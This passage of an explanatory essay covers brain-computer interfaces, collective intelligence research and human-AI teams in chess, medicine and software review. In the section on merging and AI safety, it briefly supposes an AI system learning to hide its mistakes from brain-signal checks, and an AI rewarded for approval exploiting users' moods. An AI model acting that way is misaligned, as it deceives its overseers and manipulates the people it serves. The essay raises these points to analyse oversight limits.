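Zheng and Meister also list some higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They calculate 13 for listening to a presentation, but also cite a study that measured 39 for speech in 17 languages. The second speech figure is probably higher because it takes less account of how predictable whole sentences are. Ten bits per second is best read as a round number for a range of about five to 50.

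Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses collect. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think this contrast explains what they call "the Musk illusion". Ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and people feel as if they had all of them at once because any of them is possible. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

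In a reply summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he was convinced by the estimate for conscious tasks, which are what matter for giving instructions to an AI system.

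The implant maker Paradromics tries to put a number on movement in Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each group ten positions and updates them ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation treats every posture as equally likely and every joint as independent. In a real person, knees and ankles move together and each posture largely predicts the next, so the true rate for such a coarse description would be much lower. The company's argument about experience is better. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, but hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to build high-rate implants for people who have lost a sense or the use of their limbs, but it does not support Musk's plan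 for healthy people, who already have those abilities.

Nobody has ruled out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so bypassing the body might bring some gain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more pessimistic, and said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get round the limit. Implants will eventually provide a direct test. The best cursor score so far, just over 10 bits per second, is about where Zheng and Meister would expect progress to slow down, but one participant's score isn't enough to show whether they are right.

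### What a direct link might still add

An interface could save time without speeding up thought if it detected what someone wanted before they had finished saying it. For example, software might use brain signals and context to predict a whole request, which the user would only have to confirm. If the prediction were usually right, one yes-or-no decision would replace 25 words. But phones and AI assistants already predict what users want, so brain signals would have to make those predictions noticeably better.

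The need for the user to confirm the output also limits how far this can go. Jiang distinguishes the activity an interface can record from what the user means to express. A word may be active because someone is about to say it, has just read it or is trying not to say it. A person may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. More electrodes would give software more of these possibilities to choose from, but the person would still have to approve the right one.

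Memory aids have produced a more direct benefit. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded its activity during successful remembering, built a model of that activity for each patient and used the model to stimulate the same region during later tests. The patients' scores improved by about 35 per cent. This could help people with failing memories, but the trial did not show that it would help healthy people, who can also write things down. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than four gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

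Signals written into the brain can also make movement easier. Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave a paralysed man a robotic arm and stimulated the touch area of his brain whenever its hand touched something. His typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient with a retinal implant was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business. But in 2025 Holz and colleagues reported that a newer implant, PRIMA, had meaningfully improved the vision of 26 of 32 patients with macular degeneration a year after surgery.

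Writing a complete skill into the brain looks much less likely. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and the corrections she makes as she listens. Jiang argues that copying the activity of her cortex into another person would not transfer the skill, because the pattern would have to suit that person's body and past experience. Stimulation might help a student learn faster, but the student would still have to practise.

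Brain-to-brain communication is possible too, though extremely slow. In BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues published in 2019, three people in separate rooms played a game like Tetris. Two of them could see a falling block and the gap it had to fit. Each signalled whether to rotate the block by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm. The third player could not see the gap. A magnetic coil beside her head made her see a flash for "rotate" and nothing for "don't rotate", and she sent her decision through electrodes on her own scalp.

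Five groups made the right decision in 81 per cent of trials on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The players showed that one brain can combine messages from two others, and they learned to rely on the more accurate sender. But a yes-or-no answer with that accuracy conveys only about 0.3 bits, and speaking the answer aloud would have been quicker and more reliable.

### Would merging make AI safer?

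Altman hoped that people and machines would have no reason to fight if they were on the same team. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the related argument that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster. Both depend on the human half of the combined system having real influence over the machine half.

A faster connection does not change the goals that an AI system acquired in training. At best, it lets someone supervise the system more closely, but only as fast as that person can think. Suppose a system makes 1,000 important decisions a second. A person who can make ten binary decisions a second could approve or reject at most 1 per cent of them, with no time to learn what any of them was about. Adding electrodes would not raise that limit unless it also made the person think faster. In practice, users would approve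 summaries written by the system itself.

A person can direct a faster system by setting its aims, much as a chief executive directs a company without checking every invoice. Brief instructions can be enough if the system understands the background, but it must also interpret them as the person intended and report problems honestly. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee either, so merging depends on a solution to the safety problem more than it provides one. If developers had that solution, the person could give the same instructions by voice.

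Brain signals could make a smaller contribution. They can show that someone has noticed a mistake before they say so, and a system could pause whenever it detected this. This would be a useful extra check as long as the person still understood what the system was doing. But if developers trained the system to avoid triggering these signals, it might learn to hide its mistakes instead of making fewer.

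### Manipulation, privacy and price

An interface that detects its user's moods would show its operator which messages make the user anxious, tempted or trusting. An advertiser, a political campaign or an AI system rewarded for gaining approval could use this information. If the interface could also stimulate the brain, an operator might produce the feeling of trust directly. Users would have no obvious way to tell whether their sudden confidence came from good judgement or from the device, whereas they can check a suspicious claim on a screen by asking somebody else.

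The harm a hacker could do would depend on whether the interface only reads from the brain or also writes to it. With a read-only device, a hacker could steal recordings or send messages in the user's name. If the device also writes, the hacker could cause unwanted sensations or disrupt movement. Manufacturers could reduce these dangers by keeping reading and writing on separate hardware, limiting the strength of stimulation with physical circuits that software can't override, and giving users an off switch, but these measures wouldn't protect users from the manufacturer itself.

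Present implants pose little threat to private thoughts because they cover a small area and respond to deliberate effort. Merge wants to cover most of the brain, including the areas involved in emotion and silent thought. In 2023 Tang, Huth and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined, using only an MRI scanner's measurements of blood flow. The decoder needed about 16 hours of training on each volunteer, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. A device worn all day would collect 16 hours of data on the first day, and its wearers might not remember to distract themselves.

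The cost would decide who could use the technology. Core Memory estimates that producing enough of the gene therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A wearable device like Bridge's could be much cheaper. If the interface greatly improved its users' work, they could earn more and buy later improvements before others. Other workers might feel pressure to accept brain surgery or gene therapy to keep their jobs. These risks depend on the interface being better than a phone, which no one has shown.

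### The steps still missing

Merge would have to achieve several things before a healthy person could benefit:

1. Build an ultrasound device that is small enough to wear or implant and sensitive enough to decode intentions quickly.
2. Find proteins that respond faster than blood flow and do not harm human neurons over many years.
3. Deliver the genes for those proteins to neurons across the brain, which no existing gene therapy can do.
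4. Show in trials that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks, and then meet the stricter standard that healthy users would require.
5. Show that users can do something with it that they can't do as well with a phone, a headset or an AI assistant.

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they describe different devices. Altman wrote in 2017 that most guesses for the date of a merger, or of humans being surpassed, fell between 2025 and 2075. In his later essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagined progress so fast that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" could arrive a year after some other major breakthrough. Neuralink plans to put implants in healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, but doing so would not show that the implants improve on what those people can already do.

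Merge's own estimate, that it will take decades to build an interface that reads much of the brain, is the most believable. Advanced AI could help design better proteins and decoders, but researchers would still have to watch patients for years to learn whether a permanent change to their neurons is safe. If artificial general intelligence arrives in the 2030s, people will have to manage its arrival without such an interface.

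## Groups of people as a single problem-solver

People can combine their minds without surgery or gene therapy, by talking and writing to one another. Committees, companies and research teams already solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, but it is uncertain how far a group can surpass its members. For a long time psychologists tested groups on particular tasks but had no general way to measure this, and nobody knew whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people are.

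### One score for a whole group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many scores. A single factor, general intelligence, usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups.

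Researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. One factor, which the researchers called c (for collective intelligence), accounted for 43 per cent of the differences between groups in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

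A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at draughts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its members' average intelligence correlated with that result at 0.18, which could easily be chance. Across both studies, c was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence (0.15) or to that of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

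The 43 per cent is less impressive than it looks. If five tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor's share is:

(1 + 4r) / 5

Even five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42 per cent, so the headline figure is mostly a modest correlation stated another way. Also, c only compares groups with one another, so a high score doesn't show that a group did better than its best member would have done alone.

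### The argument over replication

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Some of the correlation between tasks may also have come from groups that weren't trying, since they would do badly on every task. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that a team's results depend on several things, including leadership and communication, and that no single factor can predict them.

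Woolley's side then produced much more data. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, c. How members worked together best predicted c. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described this as about twice as important as individual skill. But all the studies were the team's own, and only about half had been published.

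*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in all their attempts, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. On average, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half the original result for draughts. Earlier reviews had put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.28, so c may be no better a predictor than ordinary intelligence tests. In the five samples that allowed a direct comparison, the correlation for intelligence was only 0.06, but five samples are too few for a reliable estimate.

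Rowe also ran a replication with Hattie and Munro, reported in *High-performing teams* (2024), that tested 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors, one for vocabulary tasks and one for reasoning, brainstorming and memory tasks, fitted the scores better than a single factor. A group's total score was not significantly related to how equally its members talked, their skill at the eyes test or the share of women. The total score also did not predict how well the group ranked equipment for surviving on the Moon. However, a study of 29 groups could easily miss a real correlation of 0.26, and even the two-factor model fitted poorly.

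Woolley's group now has a more complicated model too. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted best. Some groups are probably better than others across a range of similar tasks. The stronger claim, that groups have a general intelligence largely separate from their members', still needs clear confirmation from an independent team.

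### Why a majority can be right more often than its members

A group can beat its members without any talent for working together. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem, about votes between a right and a wrong answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it requires each voter to be right more often than not, and the voters' errors to be independent. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

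P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

Real voters hear the same witnesses, read the same reports and learn the same methods, so they tend to be wrong together. The effect is easiest to calculate for a group that averages its members' estimates. If each estimate has variance v (a measure of how widely its errors spread) and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent people it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

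m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Group size | Majority right if errors are independent | Independent people the group is worth at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 11 | 75% | 3.7 |
| 101 | 98% | 4.8 |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 5.0 |

m never exceeds 1/r, however large the group becomes, so at r = 0.2 a whole nation's combined estimate is no more accurate than that of five independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated such bounds and found that they tend to be very low. Experiments fit this pattern. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, pairs of people estimated more accurately than individuals, but adding people beyond about 20 hardly improved accuracy.

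For majority votes the formula is only a rough guide, because different kinds of shared error can produce the same correlation. Suppose each member is right 70 per cent of the time in four-fifths of cases, but only 20 per cent of the time in the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Overall, each member is still right 60 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 will get nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time. That is better than the formula suggests (about 70 per cent), but adding a million voters would not improve it. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that voting can't reduce the error rate below a certain level whenever a shared cause can make members more likely to be wrong than right.

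Checking can achieve more than voting with fewer people. Aksu proves that when a reviewer accepts an answer, the odds that it is right rise by the ratio

(chance of accepting a right answer) / (chance of accepting a wrong one)

A person who is right 60 per cent of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right. A reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones triples those odds to 4.5 to 1, so 82 per cent of accepted answers are right. A second such reviewer with independent errors raises the figure to 93 per cent, so the three people do better than a majority vote of 11 people like the first. However, about half of the answers fail at least one review and must be redone. Checking also depends on mistakes being easy enough to recognise, which is usually true of a mathematical proof but often not of a business plan.

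Such checks are very important when work has many steps. If a project has 20 steps, each done correctly 95 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result, the project succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

### What coordination costs

Working together can make people less productive. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which people listed as many items in a category as they could. Groups that talked came up with fewer different items than the same number of people working separately.

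Communication also takes more time as a group grows. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Each person in the largest group might need to keep up with 999 colleagues, but has no more time to do it than someone in a group of ten.

Hierarchy removes most of these channels. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 45 pairs in each team and another 45 among the leaders. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. But information has to pass through more people. With ten subordinates per manager, an organisation of a million people needs about six levels, and if each level passes on 80 per cent of what matters, only 26 per cent reaches the top.

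A flat organisation can instead fail by overcorrecting. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models a large group whose members vote on how to correct a policy, see the result and vote again. The larger the group, the more decisively its majority reacts to a small error. Above a certain size, the group overcorrects every time and swings back and forth. Extra layers of hierarchy damp the swings but add delay, and with too many layers a correction arrives after its deadline. McCaul proposes ways to look for these patterns in real organisations, but so far his evidence is mathematical.

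Markets coordinate people with even less communication. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers worldwide use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. But a price is a single number, so it works best for goods that people already buy and sell. An engineer can't learn from it why a design failed. Traders who copy one another also make correlated errors, which is how bubbles form.

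Written records let one person explain something once to any number of readers, including people who join the group years later. They replace conversations with reading, but each reader still has to find the right document and understand it.

### What the Polymath projects achieved

In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on his blog towards a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who fills a fixed share of a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Gowers asked people to post ideas in short comments before working them out fully, so that others could correct or extend them.

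Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported in Nature that 27 people posted about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, by which time the main problem was probably solved. The proof later appeared under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath. The 27 participants could have formed 351 pairs, but on the blog they all shared one public record. A newcomer would have needed 12 hours to read its 170,000 words at the usual speed for ordinary prose, and mathematics takes much longer. A small number of specialists did most of the work, and Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, put considerable effort into organising and summarising the discussion.

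A later project, Polymath8, makes it easier to separate what the network did from what individuals did. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. Mathematicians had tried for generations to prove any such limit. Tao then organised a collaboration to lower it. Zhang's argument had several parts that people could improve separately:

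1. Some participants sharpened the estimates of how evenly primes are spread among certain sequences of numbers.
2. Others used those estimates to reduce the size of the pattern of numbers that the proof required.
3. A third group searched by computer for the narrowest pattern of that size.

An improvement in one part fed into the next, and anyone could see the current record on a shared web page. Within a few months the limit had fallen to 4,680, nearly 15,000 times lower than Zhang's. Then James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, found a different method on his own and reached 600. Tao had independently found much the same idea. Maynard joined the collaboration, which used the new method to lower the limit to 246 by April 2014.

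The Polymath network was very good at improving a method once somebody had found it, and probably much faster than any one participant working alone. But both of the new methods came from individuals. Polymath had no way to produce such ideas on demand, and several of its other projects ended without solving their problem.

### Are firms and states already superintelligent?

*SRG 4* says Bostrom's case for networks and organisations also rests on better ways to pool information and fewer bureaucratic failures, and it mentions the internet as a candidate for superintelligence. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have capabilities no individual has.

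Part of this disagreement is about the word "superintelligence", since Bostrom's definition excludes every existing firm and state. If the threshold were outperforming one unaided person, nearly every large company would pass. AISafety.info gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any single engineer.

Sources also disagree about which problems a group can solve. Groups do best when they can split a task into parts and work on them at the same time. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which gets through far more accounts than one accountant. But AISafety.info argues that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, because a group can't grasp an idea that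 is beyond all its members.

Somebody in a group has to have the idea, as in Polymath8, but the group can rely on something that no member understands as a whole. Nobody knows every detail of a modern airliner, yet it flies. Each engineer understands one part and trusts colleagues' tests of the others. However, no member can notice a connection between two details if nobody knows both.

A commenter replying to AISafety.info argued that a clever enough organisation of ordinary people could imitate a greater mind. This is correct in principle, because people with pencils can carry out any calculation a computer can. Carlsmith's figure for the brain's work is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If eight billion people each did one multiplication every ten seconds, with no mistakes or delays in passing on results, they would need about two weeks to reproduce one second of thought. They would be acting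 as very slow computer parts, and their own intelligence would contribute nothing.

Bostrom's claim is therefore hard to rule out but unlikely to come true through people alone. Language, writing and printing have made humanity vastly more capable, but this took thousands of years. Better organisation will probably bring further gains, mainly on problems that people can divide up and whose answers they can check. But adding members helps little if they make the same mistakes, and members still read, talk and think at human speed. Adding AI to the group could remove some of these limits, but then the AI might be doing most of the problem-solving.

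### Drifting goals and groupthink

An organisation can pursue something that hardly anyone in it would have chosen. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Managers treated meeting sales targets as a sign of good business, and staff who feared for their jobs met the targets by faking sales. Customers paid fees for accounts they hadn't asked for, and the bank fired thousands of employees and paid billions of dollars in penalties.

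Human members provide some protection. An organisation acts through people, who can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, so it would find it harder to work against everybody's interests than a machine with no human parts would. The protection is weaker if each person sees only a small piece of what the organisation does, or would lose their career by objecting. Laws, elections and competition add outside control. AI Impacts asks whether such controls work only by making institutions less capable, and whether they would still work on a much more intelligent group. A government with separate courts and a legislature is slower than a dictatorship, but more people can catch its mistakes.

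Groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the 1970s, is the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too early because members keep their doubts to themselves. One of his main examples was the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the plan in private, later regretted saying so little in the meetings.

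Under the formula for shared errors, eleven advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.7 independent people. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.8, though they will probably feel more confident because everyone agrees. A committee of emulated copies of one person could be equivalent to barely more than one person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) warns that social influence can amplify correlated errors, and it favours collecting independent choices before combining them. Committee members can write down their judgements before anyone speaks and discuss their reasons afterwards. The written answers will also show how much they disagreed at the start.

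## People and AI systems working together in organisations

People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so an AI system can help a group in ways that another person often can't. But once the AI system is better at the task than the people are, they may only hinder it. Researchers can test this by comparing a human-AI team, in which people and AI systems share one task and produce one result, with the AI system working alone. Chess players were among the first to make this comparison.

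### Human-computer chess

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played an Advanced Chess match in León, Spain, in which both used computers. Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists four more such events in León, the last in 2002. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and machines.

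Two amateurs won the first freestyle chess tournament, in June 2005. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had ratings of only 1685 and 1398, but with three computers they beat teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Computing power alone was not enough to win. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that two versions of the supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to get through the main tournament.

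Two years later, computers playing alone were much closer to matching teams of people and computers. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then finished sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess engine Rybka, won with help from his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

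The computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked for the teams' advantage in all eight events. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers from the same years, using Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when he ranked them by average error. The teams seem to have found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it. The comparison is imperfect because some freestyle entrants were computers playing alone.

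Chess engines kept improving. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's job had usually been to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice, and a program now makes that choice too. The writer Gwern, whom avturchin quotes in *Gwern about centaurs*, thinks human-computer teams had the advantage for barely a decade, which fits the dates.

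Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move and may use engines, is the best remaining evidence that a human can add something to a chess engine. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, argues in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that a person who understands the machine can still overcome it by investing an enormous amount of time. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he explains that he chose one opening partly because his opponent had played it inaccurately before. An engine that only looks for the best move would not take that into account.

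But such choices rarely changed the result. 200 Open Games' *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) counts 119 genuine results in that championship, after excluding the games of a player who withdrew and a game that someone resigned in a level position. Only three were decisive, and two of those came from one-move blunders. An engine would have been very unlikely to make those blunders, so human choices may have decided more games through mistakes than through good play.

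### Experiments outside chess

Most work is less well defined than chess, so people might be useful for longer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a team would score lower than the better partner alone about 56 per cent of the time.

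The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and the teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as writing or making images, the teams beat the better partner by 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could easily be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The results also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The team outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, teams will do worse than AI systems alone on more tasks as the systems improve.

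In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Hardly any of these papers were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | Experiments to mid-2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
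| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer experiments therefore confirm the older result. However, only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also accepted only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to test models that are no longer the best.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This may be because each did what it was good at, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts in advance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision.

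### When adding a human helps

Suppose an AI system and a doctor each judge the same 100 scans. The AI judges 80 correctly and the doctor 70. They are both right on 58 scans and both wrong on eight. They disagree on the other 34, of which the AI gets 22 right and the doctor 12.

If the doctor has the final say and changes nothing when they agree, then:

team's score = AI's score + AI errors the doctor corrects − correct AI answers the doctor overturns

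| How the doctor settles disagreements | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 12 | 22 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Overrules the AI only when she is confident | 9 | 5 | 84 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 12 | 0 | 92 |

The doctor is less accurate than the AI, yet she could raise the score by up to 12 points. To do that, she has to be right where the AI is wrong and recognise which cases those are. If she overruled it at random, the team would be less accurate than the AI alone.

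Suppose a new model gets 95 scans right, and the doctor is right about three of its five errors. Since she is still right about only 70 scans in total, she disagrees with 28 of the model's correct answers. If she knew exactly when to overrule the model, she would add three points, but overruling three correct answers would cancel that gain. Something similar probably happened in chess.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that when the AI is the more accurate partner and the team keeps any answer on which both agree, the team is more accurate than either partner alone only if the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. The paper also examines seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of them, the team was more accurate than either the clinicians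 or the AI alone.

Radiologists reading knee scans with an AI did worse than the AI alone, with 77 per cent of their final decisions correct compared with the AI's 80 per cent. When they kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. In a study of bowel lesions, doctors working with an AI were correct 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the doctors alone and 73 per cent for the AI alone. When these doctors kept their own answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

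Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in the four studies where the team failed ignored good advice from the AI more often than they accepted bad advice, which suggests a different problem. Clinicians who began with a wrong answer and then saw the right one from the AI kept the wrong answer 59 to 84 per cent of the time.

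People seem to judge disagreements with an AI better when they know the task well. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at two different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate and people working with the AI were 69 per cent accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate and people working with the AI were 90 per cent accurate. This is a problem for anyone who wants human experts to supervise a better system, because they would be least able to spot its mistakes where it is furthest ahead of them.

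### Doctors and newer models

Some of the best recent tests of people working with AI come from medical diagnosis. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by the same team on how to treat patients. Doctors using GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

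A better procedure for combining human and AI judgements helps. Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI made separate diagnoses, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, though the difference between it and the teams could be due to chance.

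Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American physicians cases that would normally go to a specialist in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study they have since extended. Access to a newer model, GPT-5.4, improved the physicians' treatment plans, but several AI systems working alone still scored higher. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out its good recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

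*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success. The study combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 written cases, using a formula instead of asking a doctor to choose. The formula gave more weight to more accurate sources and to diagnoses that they ranked higher. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time.

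Human knowledge therefore seems to add more as an independent opinion than as a veto. But the models in that study were from 2023 and early 2024, and each missed the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. Current models probably make far fewer mistakes for physicians to correct, so Zöller's result may not hold for them.

### Human review as the limit

People in a company can also be useful by deciding what to make and checking the result, but AI speeds up production much more than checking. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per active developer.

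Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Human reviewers looked at 89 per cent of the changes before and 68 per cent afterwards. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and AI reviewers took on much of the work. For every 100 changes the company used to make, 11 of them without human review, it now makes about 310, about 99 of them without human review.

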